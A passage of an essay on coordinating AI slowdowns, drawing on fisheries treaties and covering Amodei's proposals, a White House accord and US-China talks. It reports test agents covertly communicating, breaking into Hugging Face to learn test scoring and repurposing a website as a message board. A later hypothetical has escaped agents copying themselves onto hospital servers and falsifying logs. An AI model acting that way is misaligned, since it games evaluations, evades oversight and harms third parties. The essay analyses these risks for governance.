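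*This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working* (Balton, 2026), written by the diplomat who chaired the negotiations, traces them to a resolution that the US Congress passed in 2008. The five coastal states (Denmark acts for Greenland) first settled their own position and issued a declaration in July 2015. They then brought in Iceland and the powers with large distant-water fleets, which were China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. All ten signed in October 2018. None could leave ratification to the others, because the treaty could take effect only when all ten had ratified it, which happened in June 2021.

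Waiting would have made agreement harder. Nobody knew how many fish there were or how fishing would affect them, but no company had yet bought ships for the area and no port depended on it. Governments gave up very little, none had to renounce fishing there for good, and each could expect something in return. Balton points out that the United States limited foreign fishing near Alaska, while China, Japan and South Korea gained recognition as countries with a say in the Arctic.

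Under the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, each party may let its ships fish commercially only under rules set by a recognised fisheries organisation or by the parties together. For now there are no such rules, so in practice the parties' ships are banned from commercial fishing there. The parties also run a joint research programme to find out whether the area could support fishing. Substantive decisions need consensus, so every party has a veto.

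The ban lasts 16 years, until June 2037, and then continues in five-year periods unless a party objects. Any party can leave with six months' notice. As for states outside the treaty, the parties have promised only to encourage them to follow the rules and to use lawful means to deter ships that undermine the rules.

The ban was still in force when the parties met in Brussels in June 2026. Russian experts have attended every annual meeting since 2022, even though the invasion of Ukraine has disrupted much other Arctic cooperation. The parties have made slower progress on rules for exploratory fishing, meaning small catches to find out whether a fishery is possible. They were supposed to adopt these rules within three years of the treaty taking effect, but The Maritime Executive's *Nations Push Back the Timeline for Arctic Fishing Rules* reports that they failed to agree at a 2024 meeting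 in South Korea. The Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026) took part in further talks in Tokyo in February 2026, but WWF's *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean*, written just before the Brussels meeting, still describes the rules as unfinished.

It is hard to tell how much the Arctic treaty has achieved, because its parties thought commercial fishing there was unlikely to pay in the near future. The treaty will face a real test if someone finds a lot of valuable fish. FAO raises a similar doubt about the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. In 1988 the US government estimated that carrying out the protocol, even if no other country did, would bring the United States $1,373 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. A country facing those figures would want to act whatever others did.

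A ban on superintelligence would also come before anyone had built it. But companies have already invested heavily in the systems that may lead to it, so in that respect AI is closer to a fishery with a large fleet waiting in port.

### Ships that change flags

Governments removed many fisheries from the high seas by extending their own waters. Iceland, for example, moved its limit from four miles to 200 between 1958 and 1975. Barrett notes that these extensions have put most of the world's commercial fisheries under national control. On the high seas, a ship is subject mainly to the laws of the country where it is registered. An owner who dislikes the rules can register it in a country that has not accepted or does not enforce them, a practice known as using a flag of convenience.

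The countries offering these flags are mostly poor, but *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* found that companies from developed countries usually own and operate the ships. It also cites a review of 53 leading fishing countries in which more than half got a failing grade for their efforts against illegal and unreported fishing.

In the late 1990s, pirate ships in the Southern Ocean hunted toothfish, a valuable deep-water fish. According to *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*, profits were so high that owners who were caught abandoned their ships and bought new ones. Suppose a ship costs 1 unit, a voyage earns 1.5, and a patrol that catches the ship takes it and its cargo. The owner expects a profit as long as patrols catch the ship on fewer than 60% of its voyages.

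Patrols had some effect. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* finds that illegal fishing in the region fell substantially between 1995 and 2009. Better surveillance drove ships out of British, French and Australian waters, but some moved to the high seas and fished for a different species of toothfish. Owners also kept changing flags as enforcement tightened.

Since a ship has to land its catch somewhere, governments have also tried to control ports. The Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, sets rules for how port authorities treat foreign fishing ships. According to Dialogue Earth, a ship must first send its identity, licences and recent activities. The port then checks these details and, if it finds anything suspicious, keeps the ship out or lets it in only for inspection, without fuel or permission to unload. It also shares what it finds with other ports. If such controls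 halved the value of the cargo in the earlier example, patrols would have to catch only 43% of voyages to make illegal fishing unprofitable.

The treaty has tightened checks on foreign ships but exempts ships landing fish in their own country. Global Fishing Watch's *Study finds global treaty curbing illegal fishing* reports that domestic ships made 66% of the world's port visits in 2021, up from 45% in 2015. Some owners may have changed their ships' flags to use the exemption, though the totals don't show how many of these ships were breaking the law. China joined in 2025, but some ports remain lax, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves* (2026) cites an estimate that at least one in five wild-caught ocean fish is landed illegally.

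The sealing states had an easier task because they controlled the breeding grounds and important markets for the skins. Fishing states would need many more governments to help close every port and market to illegal fish.

### How well the comparison fits AI

| | Fur seals, 1911 | Central Arctic | Other high-seas fishing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of players** | Four states | Nine states and the EU | Any state that registers ships | Two leading states and a few companies |
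| **Are violations visible?** | Ships and unmarked skins are | Ships are | Partly, as owners change flags and unload at sea | Large data centres are, but what runs in them is not |
| **Can losses be reversed?** | Yes, over decades | Unknown | Often, if fishing stops in time | Perhaps not, if people lose control of a superintelligence |
| **Can one outsider undo the result?** | Gradually, with enough ships | Gradually, with enough ships | Rarely alone, but many can | Yes, if it can build a superintelligence |
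| **Can members share the gain?** | Yes, in skins | Yes, in research and possible future catches | Only among those who keep the rules | Income and access, yes, but hardly a military lead |
| **Speed of technical change** | Slow | Slow | Moderate | Very fast |

The small number of players favours an AI agreement, but nearly everything else in the table makes one harder. Japan entered the sealing race in 1901 and joined the treaty ten years later, when there were still enough seals for the herd to recover. If an outsider were about to build a superintelligence, the others might have less than ten months to bring it into an agreement.

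The blogger act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that AI developers also lack the long-run interest in restraint that fishers share. The table adapts the post's rankings for a single player, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Both hold back | Only the other holds back | Neither holds back | Only you hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fishing, short run** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Fishing, long run** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
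| **AI, short and long run** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

At first a fisher does best by overfishing while others hold back. As the stock shrinks, overfishing pays less, everyone can see the damage, and cheats face the same neighbours again next year. Sharing a healthy stock then becomes the best result for each fisher, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With AI, by contrast, use doesn't deplete the technology, an early lead may grow, and much of the danger is invisible to rivals. The winner may also never face the others again.

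The history of the seals suggests that act65 makes cooperation among fishers look too easy, because negotiators had to create much of the shared interest that it attributes to the nature of fishing. For years Britain denied that sealing at sea was destroying the herd, although scientists had been investigating the question since the 1890s. Canada had no seal islands and so no herd of its own to protect. It gained a lasting interest in the seals when the treaty gave it 15% of the American and Russian skins.

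The better reply, which act65 takes seriously, is the earlier argument that the AI race is also a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma if both sides believe the winner may well lose control of its AI. Fishers may learn about such shared risks from empty nets, but AI developers would have to learn about them from research and smaller failures. The race may also have more rounds than act65 assumes, since companies release new models every few months and can respond to each other's moves until somebody gains a decisive lead.

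A treaty could offer the trailing country a share of the leader's AI income or access to its models, much as the United States offered Canada skins. Canada could return to sealing at sea if the skins stopped arriving, but a country that had stopped building frontier AI might have no way to catch up. It would therefore have reason to insist on receiving these benefits from the start, and on keeping enough compute and expertise to resume work if they stopped.

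## AI companies' attempts to slow down together in 2026

Treaties take years, and companies could in principle agree among themselves sooner. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, describes what would help such agreements succeed. They argued that customers, courts and regulators give AI companies weaker reasons to be careful than they give most other companies. Buyers, for instance, can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Careful development also takes longer, which is a disadvantage if being first is valuable. They did not assume that being first is always valuable, since a company that enters a market late can use the leader's research and knows more about what customers want.

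They named five factors that help companies cooperate, and a small example shows how these factors work. Suppose a company gets a payoff of 4 if both it and its rival slow down, 3 if it races while its rival slows down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. It should slow down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will slow down is more than two-thirds.

| Factor | Change in the example | Chance needed |
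|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: both gain more by slowing down together | 4 becomes 5 | 50% |
| Low advantage: racing past a slower rival pays less | 3 becomes 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside: a race is worse for both | 2 becomes 1 | 50% |
| Low exposure: slowing down alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 | 50% |

The fifth factor is trust, which is how likely the company thinks its rival is to slow down. If the payoff from racing past a slower rival were higher than 4, no amount of trust would make slowing down the better choice, because the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

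### How the companies changed their position

In January 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to contain. If one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He hoped at most for a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny their rivals chips and chipmaking equipment, then use part of the resulting lead to build more carefully. The longer their lead, the less they would lose by slowing down.

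In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The evaluation group METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI scored the test, rather than the answers. The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* also mentions reports that OpenAI agents had turned pages of a German programming website into a message board during tests.

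The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it gave companies a concrete example of a risk they share. It may also make carelessness more expensive. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Also in July, roughly 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then advance faster than people could understand or control, and it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this progress. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it.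 He points out that people could sign without agreeing on how urgent the danger was, because the statement asked for the means to slow down later rather than a slowdown now. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in a post on 6 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he believed that no company could responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and that none had made enough progress on monitoring or on alignment (getting AI to act as people intend). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. The Tribune reports that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but Pachocki thought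 governments also had to make international coordination a priority.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, highlights another of Pachocki's points, that researchers can choose which capabilities to advance. So far they have mostly chosen to work towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI was still moving ahead, having introduced its GPT-6 Astra model three days before the post. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that on the day of the post OpenAI announced that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

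Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, welcomed the growing agreement among industry leaders but doubted that such an abstract subject would move politicians.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

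Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the shared benefit of slowing down has grown.

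First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with roughly an employee's access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic promised to let evaluators in whatever its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in the way. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

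The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a range of possible agreements with China. The least ambitious is a ban on AI help with biological weapons. The next is testing powerful models before release for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks, and a more ambitious one is an agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify. Amodei also wants to keep chips from China and stop its companies from copying American models, so that a wider American lead over the next three to five years gives both sides more room to negotiate.

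This timetable fits poorly with his own warning. If a dangerous swarm could appear within a year, a bargaining position that takes three to five years to build would come too late to prevent it. China also has little reason to regard the plan as neutral. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

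Rival companies responded within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to let in evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed outside auditors too, but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology and that there must be room for open-source models.

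*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that slowing down would hand China an advantage. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Amodei also thinks American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese companies are free to advance. He and Trump disagree about whether the United States can safely give up any of its lead, and whether the danger is real enough to justify doing so.

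### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official name for all AI, so the accord covers today's frontier models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

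1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

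None of these layers limits how fast a company may advance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Part of Amodei's first step had survived without the slowdown.

The accord is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. It does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

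In early December the White House added deadlines. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the requirements for passing an audit are settled.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom a company invites in has no such power. The same objection applies to the accord's auditors, whom the companies will hire.

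### A speed limit for self-improvement

Amodei's next proposals partly met this objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. The government could block any release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

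The speed limit is the most specific of these ideas. Companies have long used AI for small tasks in AI research, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its own successor, which could build the next, without anyone understanding the process. To draw a line between the two, Amodei suggests requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait.

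This would reduce the advantage of racing. A company that reached a new level first could not immediately use its better model to pull further ahead, and its rivals would have two or three months to catch up.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges.

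Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. If the wait stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects delays of about two and four weeks. Delaying one pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. A short wait repeated with every new model therefore gains more time than one longer delay, because other research continues during the longer delay.

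Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown by agreement with China. He disputes Amodei's expectation that careful companies will make the risks "very small" without such an agreement. If safety needs many years of work, as Lifland believes, the American lead is far too short to provide them. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would favour a pause that included everyone who matters. If he would, the main obstacles would be verification and enforcement. If he would not, he must consider a pause too costly or unnecessary even if nobody cheated.

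### Antitrust law and investors

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because customers then get less and pay more. A pact to delay better models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose were safety. Each company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down, taking its rivals' behaviour into account. The law therefore favours Amodei's strategy of setting an example, in which Anthropic adopts a practice and hopes that customers and job candidates will press other companies to match it.

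It is not always clear whether companies are following one another's example or acting on an agreement. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, but Altman saw no need to wait for one before starting on safety measures. Both may be right, since shared testing methods are easier to defend in court than a shared limit on speed. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

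A law that slowed every AI company down would avoid the problem because the companies would not have to agree on anything, just as the halibut fleet did not have to agree once the council had imposed quotas. The accord is not a law, so it can't remove the need for agreement.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors usually pay more for companies they expect to grow quickly, so a company that slows down alone before an offering may get a lower price for its shares. Karpf notes that Amodei was worried enough to write his essay but not enough to delay the offering. In Karpf's view, Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be reconciled, so the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei also says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. They disagree mainly about whether his proposals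 would bind anyone.

### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Critics, including the investor David Sacks, questioned Amodei's motives. Alberto mentions a suspicion that the essay was marketing for the share offering. Another suspicion is that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. Alberto thinks the others will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and if everyone slowed down equally, those two would keep their lead while spending less to defend it. Safety rules can also burden small companies more. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $100 million.

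This charge is stronger against some rules than others. Amodei noted in his January essay that two state laws on AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A waiting period for significantly more capable models would also mainly affect the leaders and let others gain on them. But a ban on releasing strong open models would protect companies that sell access to closed ones, which is close to Nadella's worry.

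Musk's support doesn't settle the matter, because his company is behind Anthropic and OpenAI and has its own reason to want them to slow down. But a selfish motive wouldn't prove that the danger is imaginary. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make serious harm more likely.

### Promises, actions and what outsiders can check

| Measure | What companies promised | What they had done by early December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
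|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI would give them employee-like access | Both had let evaluators in, with less access than promised | Whatever the evaluators may publish |
| Slower training | OpenAI would hold back scaling as needed | OpenAI had paused training of Astra for just over two weeks | Release dates, but not training inside the company |
| Waiting period | Anthropic would try 14 days | It had announced the trial | Almost nothing without inside access |
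| Internal teams and outside auditors | Six companies would have them by 31 December | The deadline had not passed | Whether a company names its auditor |
| Common limit on speed | No company had accepted one | Nothing | – |

OpenAI's pause came before Astra's release to a limited group of users. The Indian Express reported that the company's largest planned training run was also on hold in September while it put new guardrails in place. Unlike a public statement, these delays set back OpenAI's own work. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop and fix a system whose agents had misbehaved, so the pause is weak evidence about whether it would wait for a rival.

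Amodei promised evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and most of the permissions of an internal risk team. Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them quite that much access, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would stop a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its actual policy.

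Inside access matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing fails when companies can hide new models for long. Evaluators could shorten that time, but only if companies let them see the training runs and report what they find to a regulator or the other companies.

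## The United States–China dialogue on AI

An agreement among American companies can't bind Chinese ones, so the last of Amodei's three steps is up to governments. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. They had not agreed to limit what either country builds or how fast.

The United States and China took their first joint position on AI in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). Agreeing was probably easy, since neither seems to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The agreement still allows a president to rely on AI for the warning that missiles are coming or for a list of possible responses, and researchers have found that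 some language models lean toward nuclear options in simulated crises.

Officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI more generally. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the White House and the State Department treated those talks mainly as a way to manage the risks of an advanced technology, while China saw them more as part of a wider effort to steady relations.

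### From the trade talks to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi revived the idea of an AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, this time with their trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, in charge. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai thought this was a practical choice because the trade teams already met often. They also expected the AI talks to lean toward trade questions such as export controls.

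Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. Bessent and He held the talks in New York, but during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

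Trump and Xi approved the plan a few days later, during Xi's visit to Washington. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists it seventh of eight results. The two countries would hold an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

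Bessent has since said that future talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he added that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

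Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Bessent's wording leaves the rule unclear, because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first phrase would seem to rule out ship defences that shoot down missiles without waiting for an order. The second might allow a commander to approve an offensive once and leave AI to choose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the whole operation, which the American government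 had not explained.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue met its November deadline. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on the 24th, described a meeting as still expected that month. By early December there seems to have been no public confirmation that the meeting took place and no announcement of a delay. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted the promised "exchange" as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, the summit met the deadline, but the two presidents are unlikely to have worked out testing methods and alert procedures there.

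### Where the two accounts differ

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | AI Dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | "In" November 2026 | "By" November 2026 |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed in writing | Agreed in writing |
| **Human control of AI** | In the accounts of both summits | In Bessent's speech of 10 November |
| **Sharing of testing methods** | Not among the eight results of September | In Bessent's speech of 10 November |
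| **Humans in military decisions** | No specific limits in the Foreign Ministry's account of Shenzhen | In Bessent's interview of 20 November |

The Shenzhen understanding thus rests on Bessent's remarks, since neither government included it in a written statement after the talks, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes the official Chinese version, in which Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times. This fits what Bessent described but commits China to much less. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

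Trump's remarks are an even weaker guide to China's position. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But after Shenzhen he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. It is also unclear whether China accepted a shared name for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders would call it "super intelligence", but Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes a Chinese statement saying only that China "respects the US side's wording".

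### Confidence-building and arms control

War on the Rocks classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what they may build. Arms control sets such limits, usually with some way to check that states keep to them. A state can accept confidence-building measures simply to avoid an accidental war, but arms control requires it to give up something it would like to have.

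The best-known Cold War example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments struggled to exchange messages quickly enough, so they agreed on a direct link the following year. The United States used it during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. But the hotline did not slow the arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

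The hotline did eventually help with arms control. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union built on it by agreeing to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices for exchanging messages. Later that year they signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The hotline hadn't persuaded either side to give up missiles, but the centers gave them a trusted way to send the notices the treaty required. An AI incident channel might help in the same way if the United States and China ever agreed on limits.

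The two governments may never get that far. War on the Rocks points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 and that the great powers show little interest in new treaties. Cheating on AI limits would also be hard to detect, and states are reluctant to give up military advantages from AI before they know what those advantages will be. Confidence-building measures can collapse too, as when Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

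### Reasons against slowing down

Trump justifies continuing AI development by arguing that the United States is far ahead and that "whoever wins SI wins". He told a reporter after Shenzhen that he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

Bessent also makes a security argument, which Frudd (2026) quotes at length in *Bessent*. He says that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The break-in at Hugging Face is an obvious exception, since OpenAI had built the agents that carried it out. His argument is also much stronger against the United States slowing down alone than against a joint slowdown, which would hold back Chinese models too. It still has some force against a joint slowdown, because attackers could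 keep using the Chinese models that anyone can already download, while American companies would be slower to develop better defences.

China's government does not seem to have published a comparable case against slowing down. Its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, which does not suggest that it wants to slow down. In public, its officials mostly ask for cooperation. On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue on AI and objected to turning technology into a security or political issue, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

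Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese state media and commentators that further American restrictions will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. They would probably distrust a joint pause as well, because stopping both countries at their present level would preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. If he is right, China has more to lose from a pause than it would if it had given up.

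### What talking might change

A channel between the two governments can be valuable even if it never slows the AI race. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. Both governments would already have wanted to avoid such a war, and needed only a quick way to find out that the report was false. If the two countries routinely warn each other, one of them may also infer from an unexplained silence that something has changed.

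Talks about testing might even affect the race by changing how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Suppose a government puts the risk of losing control at 5%, then learns enough from shared tests to raise its estimate to 15%. By the calculation in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, with *D* again nine times *W*, building alone would change from a gain worth half a victory to a loss of the same size, so the government would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did.

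But the tests might convince a government that AI is safer than it had feared. They might also show two rivals that they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this can make rivals hurry in races where a small lead is decisive. The two governments could avoid this by sharing their testing methods but not the results, though each would then learn less about the danger.

So far the critics seem to be right about the race. The agreement sets no limits and no penalties, so a government that wanted to speed up in September still has the same reasons to. Bessent himself says the military understanding has nothing to do with the competition, and days before the Shenzhen meeting his department had helped write tighter controls on China's access to chips. McGuire suspects that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, although he thinks talking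 could help both governments understand the risks.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that the support of two leaders is probably not enough. Each country also needs agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on what they learn. Without them, the dialogue is "a channel rather than a process". The two countries' trade truce expires in January 2027, and because the AI talks are linked to trade, they might also stop if a dispute over chips halted the trade talks.

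### What a useful warning would contain

In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count for the incident channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

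VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes experts' views on how the two governments might use the channel. The consultant Paul Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders to hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

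Suppose several hundred agents escape from a security test at an American company and start copying themselves onto other people's servers, including some at a hospital in Guangzhou. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American addresses and can't tell whether a company has lost control or the US government has ordered an attack. When the company notices, the agents occupy 50 servers, and the number is doubling every six hours. At that rate, they will occupy 800 servers after one day and 12,800 after two.

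| What the notice gives | In this example | Why China needs it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Agents escaped from a company's test, and no government sent them | To avoid retaliating against an accident |
| **Time and scale** | The escape began at 21:40 on Friday and had reached about 50 servers by midnight | To judge how fast to act |
| **Identifying marks** | The addresses, accounts and files that the agents use | To find the affected machines |
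| **Known behaviour** | The agents copy themselves and falsify logs | To avoid relying on the hospital's own records |
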